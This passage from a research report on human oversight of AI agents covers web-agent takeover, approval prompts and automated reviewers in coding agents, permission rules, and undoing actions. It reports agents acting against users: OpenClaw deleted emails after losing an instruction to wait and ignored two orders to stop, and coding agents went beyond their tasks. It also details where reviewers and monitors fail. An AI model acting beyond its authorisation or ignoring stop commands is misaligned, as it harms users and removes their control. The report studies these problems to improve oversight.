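The two experiments suggest different fears, one that rejecting the AI will look like disobedience and the other that accepting it will look like weakness. Which fear is stronger probably depends on what the evaluator sees and how she interprets it. At the hotline, overrides attracted attention, whereas in Almog's experiment the specialist saw how often people followed the AI. The same person can feel both fears. A reviewer at an insurer might worry about missing a target if she extends a patient's stay, and about looking like a rubber stamp if she never does.

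The threshold formula for overrides can include this. As before, *q* is the probability that the output is wrong, *L* the loss that a correct override averts, *M* the loss that a mistaken override causes, and *c* the friction. A penalty for every override, like the lower bonuses in the ESMT and Frankfurt School experiment, simply adds to *c*. Other kinds of blame depend on the result. Let *a* be the blame for accepting an output that turns out to be wrong, and *b* the blame for overriding one that turns out to be right. The person gains by overriding only if

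*q*(*L* + *a*) − (1 − *q*)(*M* + *b*) > *c*, or equivalently *q* > (*M* + *b* + *c*) / (*L* + *M* + *a* + *b*).

The table uses invented numbers, with *L* and *M* at 100 and any blame also at 100.

| What the employer blames people for | Threshold with no friction | Threshold with friction of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Only mistaken overrides | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Only accepting wrong outputs | 0.33 | 0.40 |
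| Both mistakes equally | 0.50 | 0.55 |

People will accept some outputs they think are probably wrong if their employer blames them only for mistaken overrides, and will reject some they think are probably right if it blames them only for accepting wrong outputs. Blaming both mistakes equally restores the threshold of 0.50. It also makes friction matter less, because people have more at stake in getting the answer right.

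It is hard to blame staff equally for both kinds of mistake when the employer learns about only one. Almog could score every answer because he knew what was in the images. An insurer rarely finds out whether a patient who lost coverage and did not appeal still needed care, but it can easily count the extra days its staff approved. It is therefore tempting to judge staff by how often they agree with the software. It would be better to have independent clinicians re-examine a random sample of decisions, including those in which staff followed the prediction exactly. The insurer could then hold reviewers accountable for ending care too early as well as for extending it too long.

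## Web agents that a person can pause and take over

The nurse managers and insurance reviewers had to answer to an employer when they overrode the software. A web agent is an AI program that clicks, types and moves between pages in a browser, and its user can usually override it without asking anyone. The user's difficulty is stepping in at the right time, because the agent may take a step every few seconds, and a wrong step changes the page that the next step depends on.

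### How CowPilot shares control

CowPilot, an extension for the Chrome browser, gives the user a chance to object before every step. As Ou, Huq and colleagues (2025) explain in *CowPilot*, it works like this:

1. The user types a task, such as booking a flight from New York to Pittsburgh.
2. A language model reads the page and proposes one action, such as clicking a button. The extension highlights the button and displays the model's reason for choosing it.
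3. The proposal stays on the screen for up to five seconds. If the user does nothing, the extension carries it out and the model proposes the next action.
4. If the user rejects the proposal or presses pause, she can work on the page by hand for as many steps as she likes. The extension records her clicks and typing.
5. When she presses resume, the model continues from where she stopped. It receives a list of everything that she and the agent have done, with stray mouse movements removed.
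6. At the end, the model marks the task as finished or failed, and the user can change that verdict.

In one task, the agent had to find a post in a forum about space. It opened the list of forums but could not find the right one. The user opened the forum herself and pressed resume, and the agent then found the post and its comments.

Unlike an approval prompt, CowPilot treats five seconds of silence as consent. A user who agrees with a step doesn't have to do anything, but a user who looks away for longer than that has in effect approved the step too. Ou and colleagues warn that web agents may confirm a payment without the user's explicit consent, and such a short window gives little protection against that.

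### The January 2025 evaluation

In January 2025, Ou and colleagues reported a test on 27 tasks from WebArena, a set of realistic websites for testing agents. They used two 2024 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

| Who did the task | Completion rate | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task | Tasks the agent completed with its own last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
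| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.48 | 0 | 48% |
| GPT-4o with takeover | 95% | 6.36 | 1.14 | 52% |
| Llama alone | 4% | 7.00 | 0 | 4% |
| Llama with takeover | 81% | 4.77 | 4.15 | 5% |
| People alone | 89% | 0 | 9.93 | n/a |

With GPT-4o, letting people take over nearly doubled the completion rate, although they performed only 1.14 of the 7.50 steps in an average task. They usually stepped in when the agent kept repeating an invalid action or made an obvious mistake, such as opening the "Customers" tab to look for an order.

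People with the agent succeeded on 95 percent of tasks and people working alone on 89 percent, a difference of fewer than two tasks in 27 that could easily be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that people did about as well with the agent as without it, and took about a ninth as many steps themselves.

The last column of the table shows that GPT-4o took the final step in 52 percent of tasks with takeover, hardly more than the 48 percent it completed alone. This suggests that in most of the additional successes, the person finished the task herself rather than just nudging the agent.

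Llama completed only one task in 27 by itself. People interrupted it 1.15 times per task and took about 3.6 steps each time, compared with 0.73 interruptions and 1.6 steps for GPT-4o. With Llama, people also finished nearly every task themselves.

People with Llama did slightly worse than people alone, at 81 percent compared with 89 percent. One likely reason is that a person who takes over from a failing agent has to work out what has happened before she can continue. She may be on the wrong page or have a form with wrong entries in front of her. But the difference is only about two tasks, so it could also be due to chance.

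A few interventions can have a large effect because errors accumulate over a long task. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, made this point in Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026), where he said that a system with 95 percent accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability *p*, that the person notices and repairs a share *d* of the errors, and that any error she misses ruins the task. The completion rate for a task of *n* steps is then

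(1 − *p*(1 − *d*))*ⁿ*.

If the agent has a 5 percent chance of making an error at each step (*p*), it completes 36 percent of 20-step tasks alone. If a person repairs four in five errors, the rate rises to 82 percent.

The user's help adds less when the agent is better. With *p* at 1 percent, the agent completes 82 percent of tasks alone and 96 percent if she still repairs four errors in five. But the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study paid less attention when their AI was better. If the user does the same and repairs only one error in five, the agent completes 85 percent, about 3 points more than it does alone.

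The evaluation could not test this, because the users were three of the paper's authors, who knew the tool and had good reason to watch it closely. Ou and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ for other users, and that the order in which people tried the two modes may have affected the comparison. Newer models also make far fewer mistakes than GPT-4o did, so the 48 percent figure is out of date.

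The evaluation also did not isolate the effect of making intervention easy, because it compared an agent with a supervisor to an agent without one. Measuring what the pause button itself contributes would have required another group of supervisors who had to go to more trouble to stop the same agent.

### When and why people step in

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) draws on recordings of 400 tasks done with CowPilot and GPT-4o by people who had not built the tool. Twenty participants in their twenties each did 20 tasks. Ten were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for no more than $2,000, and participants chose the other ten.

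People took an average of 1.6 out of 8.7 steps on the shared tasks and 0.9 out of 7.0 on the tasks they had chosen. The exact share is uncertain because the paper's overall totals imply about 3.7 human steps per task. The recordings are a poor guide to completion rates because participants could try a task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit.

Many interventions corrected plain errors, such as the agent clicking the wrong thing, acting too early or getting stuck in a loop. People also stepped in when the agent had trouble with the website itself, like drop-down menus or captchas, the puzzles that sites use to keep programs out. Some took over as a precaution, especially if the agent had failed at the same task before or was close to a step they could not undo.

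Other interventions were about preferences. In some, the agent had ignored a stated condition, such as shoes under $100, and in others the user had left something out. Participants who asked for toothpaste might not think to name their preferred brand until they saw the agent choose another. This resembles a broken-leg case, except that the user doesn't realize her knowledge matters until she sees the agent's choice, so better instructions at the start would not remove the need for this kind of override.

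Guo and colleagues also compared how often each person stepped in, how many steps they took, how late in the task they did so, and how often they handed control back. From these measures they described four styles of supervision:

| Style | When the person steps in | What usually happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Almost never | The agent carries on to the end |
| Full takeover | Rarely, and late | The person keeps control and finishes the task |
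| Hands-on | Often, and fairly late | Control passes back and forth |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | The person makes a short correction and hands control back |

The researchers told their software to form four groups, so the result does not prove that exactly four styles exist, and 20 people is a small sample. The differences still matter for design, because a hands-on user needs quick ways to pause and resume, while a person who takes over late and finishes alone needs a clear account of what the agent has done. A hands-off user's record is harder to interpret because, like a low override rate at the child-abuse hotline, it may mean that the system worked well or that the person had stopped checking.

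### Agents that predict when a person will object

On the shared tasks, CowPilot's agent worked for an average of 93 seconds and the person for 24, but the person also had to watch while the agent worked. Participants were asked whether they had finished faster than they would have without CowPilot, and their average answer was 4.05 on a seven-point scale, which is almost exactly neutral.

Guo and colleagues therefore trained models to predict, before each step, whether the user would intervene. An agent with a good predictor could ask for help at those steps and otherwise work without interrupting the user. They tested the models on 251 steps, leaving out the hands-off users. People had intervened at about 37 of these steps.

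The best model caught 8 of the 37 interventions (21.6 percent), and half of its alarms were false. Its overall accuracy was 85.3 percent, the same as a model that never predicted an intervention would score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training but with two worked examples and time to reason, caught 57 percent but raised about 74 false alarms. Hospitals face a similar choice with drug alerts, between missing important cases and interrupting people for nothing.

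The researchers then built predictors of this kind into a new version of the agent, PlowPilot, which asks for an intervention only when it predicts one. Sixteen people used it, four of whom had taken part in the original study. Their ratings, averaged over six questions about effort, control and usefulness, were 36.8 percent better than the original participants' ratings of CowPilot. The rating for finishing faster was 5.25, compared with 4.05 for CowPilot.

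The study did not measure whether people completed more tasks correctly. If the predictors did about as well in use as in the test, they missed roughly four in five of the steps where a person would have intervened. Users may have liked PlowPilot because it interrupted them less, while more of its mistakes may have gone uncorrected. The four participants who returned had volunteered to do so, so they may have liked the tool more than the 16 who did not.

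### Telling an agent about a change instead of making it

A user can also correct an agent by sending it a message and letting it make the change. This saves her the work of taking over, but the agent has to connect the message with what it has already done.

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this on 165 web tasks with six models from 2025. A language model split each request into an opening instruction and a later message, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The later message added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition. It arrived about 60 percent of the way through the agent's original course of action, and the agent had to continue from the page it was on.

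Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the six, completed 91 of the 165 tasks when it received a message adding a requirement, compared with 22 without the message. The weakest, Mistral Large 3, completed 36 with the message. Most successes came within about ten actions of the message. The interruption seldom ruined a task that the agent would otherwise have completed (one to five cases per model).

An agent can accept a user's correction and still fail to apply it, as happened in a task on a map website. The agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user added that the trip would start from Randyland, an art museum in Pittsburgh. In one attempt, the agent left the old starting point in the "From" box and reported times for the wrong route. In another, it changed the box and had the site recalculate the route. With CowPilot, the user could have paused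 the agent and corrected the starting point herself before the agent continued.

Further messages usually helped. When Zou and colleagues spread the necessary information over several messages, Claude Opus 4.5 improved with each one, reaching 42 percent after the third. DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 12 percent after one message to 21 percent after two, but did not improve after the third.

These percentages reflect how hard the tasks are as well as how hard it is to handle an interruption. The timing of the interruptions was also artificial, because real users tend to interrupt when they see something going wrong. Still, the results show that how well an override works depends partly on the agent's ability to handle corrections. Even if a user can object easily and the agent acknowledges the objection, the result may still be wrong.

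When an AI carries out corrections well, people may prefer this to making them by hand. In *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) had 30 people correct food records of the kind an AI produces from photographs of meals. With one method, people searched a food database and edited each entry in MyFitnessPal, a diet app. With the other, they told an AI what was wrong by text or voice, or picked from suggested corrections and pictures of portions. The AI then revised the whole record, and they checked it before accepting it.

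For example, a user could say that the milk in the picture was unsweetened almond milk. The AI would replace whole milk with almond milk in the record and recalculate the calories and nutrients for the same 183 grams.

| Measure | Editing by hand | AI carries out the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of control (median, 1 to 5) | 3 | 4 |
| Trust (median, 1 to 5) | 3 | 4 |
| Workload (median, 0 to 100) | 55 | 36 |
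| Average time for five records | 318 seconds | 251 seconds |
| Average clicks for five records | 44 | 21 |
| Average error in calories | 103 kcal | 72 kcal |

People felt more in control when they did less of the editing themselves. They may have cared more about getting the record they wanted than about changing each field. They also still decided when to send the correction and whether to accept the result. Deciding whether to accept it matters because a revised record can contain changes that nobody asked for.

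The study can't show that easier correction caused these ratings. Everyone edited by hand first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison. The two methods also used different apps and food databases, which could explain the smaller calorie error. Participants received a card describing the food and how it had been prepared, so the study tested whether they could fix known errors but barely tested whether they would notice errors themselves.

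### Whether easier correction improves completion or trust

It is hard to find an experiment that changes only how easily people can correct the automation and measures task completion or trust. The closest is Roy, Zhang and Vogel's *Automation Accuracy Is Good, but High Controllability May Be Better*, in which 750 online participants did a game-like task. The researchers varied how accurate the automation was and how easily people could adjust its result by hand. *Intro to HCI 20 Automation*, a textbook chapter, describes the task as operating a simulated crane and reports that both factors affected whether people used the automation or continued manually.

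When manual correction was easy, people were as satisfied with very inaccurate automation as with accurate automation. This is good evidence that easy correction makes errors more tolerable, but it doesn't show that people finished more tasks correctly or trusted the automation. A user may be satisfied with a system because she doesn't trust it and can easily fix what it does. The result also raises a worry familiar from Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments, that people who can adjust a poor system may keep using it when they should stop.

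In *Assistant or Actor* (2026), students gave several tasks to the same AI agent. They trusted it least when it handled email (an average rating of 3.10), which was also the task where they most wanted to approve its actions first (4.65). Trust was highest (3.95) and the wish for approval lowest (2.50) when the agent only made a recommendation, which they could accept or reject. This suggests that people trust an agent more when they can still reject its work. Both tasks had moderate stakes, so stakes probably don't explain the difference in trust. But writing an email and making a recommendation are different kinds of work, which may also have affected the ratings.

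A direct test would give everyone the same agent and the same tasks, and randomly vary only how much effort it takes to stop and correct the agent. Researchers would count correct completions, missed errors and needless interruptions, then see whether people chose to use the agent again. Without such a test, the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that attentive people who can take over from a fairly unreliable web agent complete many more tasks than the agent does alone.

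### An agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta who works on keeping AI systems under human control, reported that she had been unable to use her phone to stop an AI agent. The agent was OpenClaw, which is open-source and runs on the user's own computer, in her case a Mac mini. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

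This arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that the agent ran out of space for the text it was working with. The software then compressed the earlier part of the session to make room, a process called compaction, and lost her instruction to wait. The agent began deleting emails. Tom's Hardware reported that Yue twice ordered it to stop, in different words, but it continued until she ran to the Mac mini and shut down its processes.

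The account comes from Yue's own posts, which included screenshots of her orders to stop, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Windows Central wrote that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

Yue had most of what Sterz, Baum and colleagues think an effective overseer needs. She understood the system, saw the error in time and wanted to stop it, but from her phone she lacked the causal power to do so. Her instruction to ask for approval and her later orders to stop were text for the language model to interpret, and nothing forced the agent to obey them. Shutting down the processes worked because it did not depend on the model. CowPilot's pause button has the same advantage, since it halts the program that carries out the agent's actions.

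Compaction explains how the original instruction disappeared, but not why the agent did not obey two new orders to stop. At a technology conference the following week, the researcher Kate Crawford cited the case and called for audits that trace an agent's actions from beginning to end, as Ahmed (2026) reported in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. Such a trace might show whether the stop orders reached the model too late or reached it and had no effect, two faults that need different repairs.

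OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, suggested typing the command "/stop", according to the blog Intelligibberish (2026). A dedicated command may be more reliable than an ordinary sentence, but only for users who know it exists, and someone in a hurry will probably type "stop". After the incident, the agent saved a rule in its memory requiring it to present a plan and get approval before acting. The blog pointed out that a later compaction might remove that instruction too.

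Even a dependable pause button offers limited protection when a single action has many effects. CowPilot allows five seconds to object to each action, so a user would have 200 chances to stop an agent that deleted 200 emails one at a time, but only five seconds to stop one that selected them all and deleted them with one click.

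## Approval prompts in coding agents

Summer Yue's only safeguard was a written instruction telling OpenClaw not to act until she agreed. An approval prompt in a coding agent is a stronger safeguard, because the program that carries out the agent's actions waits until the user answers. Its main weakness is that the user may get dozens or hundreds of prompts a day and approve nearly all of them.

Coding agents run commands on the developer's computer as they write and change software. Some commands only read files, while others delete them, install programs, send data over the internet or change a system that customers are using. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that these effects may never show up in the finished code. A developer who reviews only the code can therefore miss them.

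### The user, a second model or a rule

In the simplest arrangement, a person approves each action. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. OpenAI's agent, Codex, prompts the user less often because it works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can usually touch only the current project. By default it also has no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The user gets a prompt when the agent tries to do something outside those limits.

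Alternatively, a second model can review the agent's actions and refer some of them to the user, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent may read files and edit the project without review, and the second model reviews most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. If it blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user gets the approval prompts again.

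Users can also set standing rules in advance. In Claude Code, for example, they can write rules to allow, refuse or ask about a type of command. Products often combine all these methods, though not always well. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

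Automated review can remove nearly all the interruptions from approval prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Codex's use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Manual approval would have interrupted a person for each of the other 720. The reviewing model approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found another way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

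Without automated review, many users get rid of the approval prompts, which leaves no review at all. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

### Anthropic's case for automated review

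These usage figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced in August that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start with automated review. Anthropic's documentation now lists this as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, with a few exceptions. Anthropic sells the product, and it both gathered the data and used it to justify the new default.

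Users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, but this doesn't by itself show that they were careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. Researchers have to find out which approvals were mistakes, as with hospital drug alerts.

Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers stopped it 13.6 percent of the time. The automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic's totals imply the following breakdown:

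| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers were hardly looking at the commands, and they stopped only six of the 116 that the reviewer missed. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like habituation, in which people respond less to a signal the more often they see it. Part of the decline could have another cause, since testers who click quickly may be more likely to reach their 50th prompt. Reducing the number of prompts might bring the rate back to 17 percent, but people would still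 miss about five in six dangerous commands.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk. Developers might check a command more carefully if it could delete their own work. But they also know their projects well and may be in more of a hurry, so the 13.6 percent is a rough guide to what happens in real work.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged that 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automated review contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, and the percentages describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, that alone could produce a gap.

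Among Team and Enterprise customers, adopters of automated review shipped about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed code changes. But they chose to adopt it, and the busiest developers may have switched first, so automated review may not have caused the increase. Some of the changes may also be wrong, so the number of pull requests isn't a completion rate.

The automated reviewer makes mistakes too. In an earlier test by Anthropic, it blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents but missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote that the system was no substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high, and in August it still advised people to check major changes to live systems themselves. The tester study compared the reviewer with people behaving as they usually do, and most of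 them were not careful.

### Habit or justified trust

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that attention fades. It draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115. A third of those who answered the survey's questions on permissions said they had become less careful about requests over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something."

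Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily take the same care with its approval prompts. In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing the dangers didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some actions without a close look, compared with 43 percent of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users may both hear of more problems and click through more prompts.

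Habit is harder to tell from justified trust when people review an agent's finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9 percent in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, and their comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. Their approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so they had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the more likely explanation, partly because of the drop in comments. But the agents received updates during the study, and better code would also earn more approvals and need fewer comments.

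### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Developers who stop approving each action may still be supervising the agent in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of them. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

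Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, although people who found the agent unreliable may have given up long before their 750th session. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users let more than 90 percent of turns run uninterrupted.

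Interruptions can't fully replace approvals. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 percent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone watching can catch such problems because they develop over minutes, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone can stop it.

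### Rules that mostly said "ask"

People who tire of prompts could decide in advance what the agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sorting email and arranging a trip to the airport. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, such as trying to buy a $25 lounge pass and to read the user's private messages.

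One group approved or denied every action. For another, a model had already allowed eight actions and referred ten to the person. The third group first set a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They could allow such actions, refuse them, or have the assistant ask each time.

| | Person approves each action | Model refers some actions to the person | Person sets standing rules |
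|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent on decisions, including rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The standing rules gave the weakest protection. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from approving each action was statistically significant, but the difference from automated review was not. Participants completed most of the required actions under all three arrangements and felt about equally in control.

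The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision to the person. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually approved the action when prompted. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. If these participants had approved overreach at the same rate as people who saw every action, they would have blocked about 61 percent of it, almost exactly the same share as that group.

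It isn't clear why they approved so much more, because Yan did not collect their reasons. Perhaps having written rules made them feel that they had already taken precautions. Some of them also overrode views they had given before the simulated day began, when participants said how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions. In 56 cases, someone with standing rules who had answered "never" later received a prompt for that kind of overreach, and they approved 24 of these prompts.

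Some of this overreach was welcome. When the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm the flight, 88 percent of the people who saw every action agreed, and in real life they might have been glad of the call. No one's money or private messages were at stake. Yan recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar without them.

### Why the two studies rank people and models differently

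In Anthropic's study, the automated reviewer did far better than people. In Yan's study, people who were asked to approve every action blocked slightly more overreach than people with automated review, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The results probably differ mainly because the two reviewing models had different powers. Anthropic's model could block a command, so the 89 percent measures the model's own decisions. Yan's model could only allow an action or refer it to the person. It referred all seven overreach actions, and people then approved 46 percent of them.

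Yan's model referred every overreach action to a person, so refusing everything it referred would have blocked all the overreach. But it would also have blocked three actions that the tasks required, including the $35 ride to the airport. The completion figures imply that people approved those three about 89 percent of the time, so they did distinguish to some extent between what they had asked for and what they had not.

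Participants in Yan's study stopped 60 percent of overreach when they saw every action, while testers in Anthropic's study stopped only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. Yan's participants read descriptions in ordinary language, such as "Read your private messages," while the testers saw commands. Yan's participants also had more reason to check, since seven of their 18 decisions involved overreach and each tester saw only one planted command per session.

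The studies also measured different mistakes. A command that destroys data is dangerous no matter who asked for it, and a model can learn to recognize it, but whether a lounge pass is overreach depends on what the user wanted.

### Which decisions deserve a person's attention

Claude Code users reject only 3 percent of permission prompts but 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. A plan describes what the agent intends to do before it edits anything, and the user can approve it, change it or tell the agent to keep planning. Many rejections are therefore requests for a better plan, which shows that people engage with this decision and often have something to add. The difference in rejection rates doesn't prove that people are 13 times as alert to danger when they read a plan.

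Plans also expose the mistakes that developers most often correct. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34 percent intervened because it was about to run a risky command. When asked where they wanted the agent to stop and check, 65 percent chose changes to critical or security-sensitive code and 57 percent chose ambiguous instructions.

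A sensible plan can still lead to a harmful command. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and the agent changed others as well. Individual actions therefore still need to be checked. In Claude Code, a user who approves a plan can leave those checks to the automated reviewer. This is a reasonable division of labor, since the person judges the purpose once and the model, which doesn't get tired, checks the many steps.

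A sandbox can spare users many approval prompts. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, cite Anthropic's report that automatically approving sandboxed actions cut Claude Code's prompts by 84 percent. They add that this is safe only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly.

The remaining prompts should cover information that the user has and the model lacks. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The user could settle that with one answer if the prompt described the consequence plainly. Prompts should also show whether the user can undo the action, as Salerno and colleagues recommend, because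 a mistake that is easy to reverse needs less attention beforehand.

People also need something to check when an agent asks for approval. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve several risky types of action without looking closely. Those developers may be more careful people, but a comparison gives a reviewer more to examine than a request for permission alone.

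Repeated approvals are a poor basis for new rules. Yan suggests that after a user has approved several messages to the same person, the system could propose a rule allowing messages to that person. Salerno and colleagues warn that such approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. Under Yan's proposal, the user would have to confirm the rule, but this helps only if the user reads that prompt more carefully than the earlier ones.

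Some decisions need no prompt because the answer is always the same. In Yan's experiment, every attempt to read private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without stopping any required action. Only 10 of the 35 people chose that rule, and 23 chose "ask." In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Someone that certain is better off setting a rule that the program enforces. Claude Code's automated reviewer also follows limits that a user states in conversation, but Anthropic warns that compaction can remove them, which is how Yue's agent lost her instruction to wait.

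## Undoing what an AI agent has done

Instead of approving an agent's actions in advance, a user can let it act and reverse its mistakes afterwards. But an undo button can't always bring back the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a paper from November, set out three conditions for restoring it exactly:

- The software saved the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
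- The user is already allowed to write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Suppose an agent enters the wrong prices on a company's website. The site's software may have saved the old page, but an employee who notices the error can't fix it alone if only the web manager can publish changes. If a customer has already ordered at the wrong price, restoring the old page doesn't cancel the order. A log of the agent's actions may record the old prices without giving the employee permission to restore them or a way to reverse the order.

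### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to sort agents' actions into five classes, each with a suggested rule for when the agent should ask. The workplace examples in the table are illustrations.

| Class | What repair requires | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Read a sales report | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the saved state | Edit a private draft that has a saved copy | Act, then notify the user |
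| R2, compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost | Order supplies that the shop takes back for a fixed fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Remove a colleague's access to the payroll system | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing will repair it | Email a confidential price list to a customer | Never act alone |

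The classes measure how hard an action is to undo, not how much harm it does. A thank-you note to a customer is R4 because nobody can unsend it, while a large mistaken purchase may be R2 and still leave the company short of cash until the refund arrives. Waghmare and Sufi therefore present the scheme as an addition to judgments about severity and permission.

A registry drafted with AI assistance lists 536 tools that agents can use, such as functions that save code or close a browser tab. It places 333 of them in R0, the class for tools that change nothing. Of the other 203, it places 115 in R4 and only 31 in R1.

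Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. His ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher (harder to undo) for 67 and lower for 6. He is one of the paper's two authors and gave most of his ratings by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, so this was not an independent check. The sample included every tool in R1 and R2, the classes with the most frequent disagreement. With each class weighted by its size in the registry, the two sets of ratings agree on about 74 percent of tools.

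The disagreement over R1 matters most because an agent may use R1 tools to change things without asking. Of the 31 tools the registry placed in that class, Sufi's review left only one. Some of the differences came from assumptions about whether an outsider might see the change and who could make the repair. Both depend on the workplace, so they can't be determined from a tool's name.

### Restoring a file can erase a colleague's work

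Even when all three conditions hold, restoring the earlier state may be the wrong repair. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a text file, in some tests made a further edit on behalf of a colleague, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The simplest method restored the whole saved copy. A more cautious one did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit.

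The third method was a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. The agent made any changes between the saved copy and the agent's version, and the colleague made any later ones. The merge can then remove the agent's changes and keep the colleague's.

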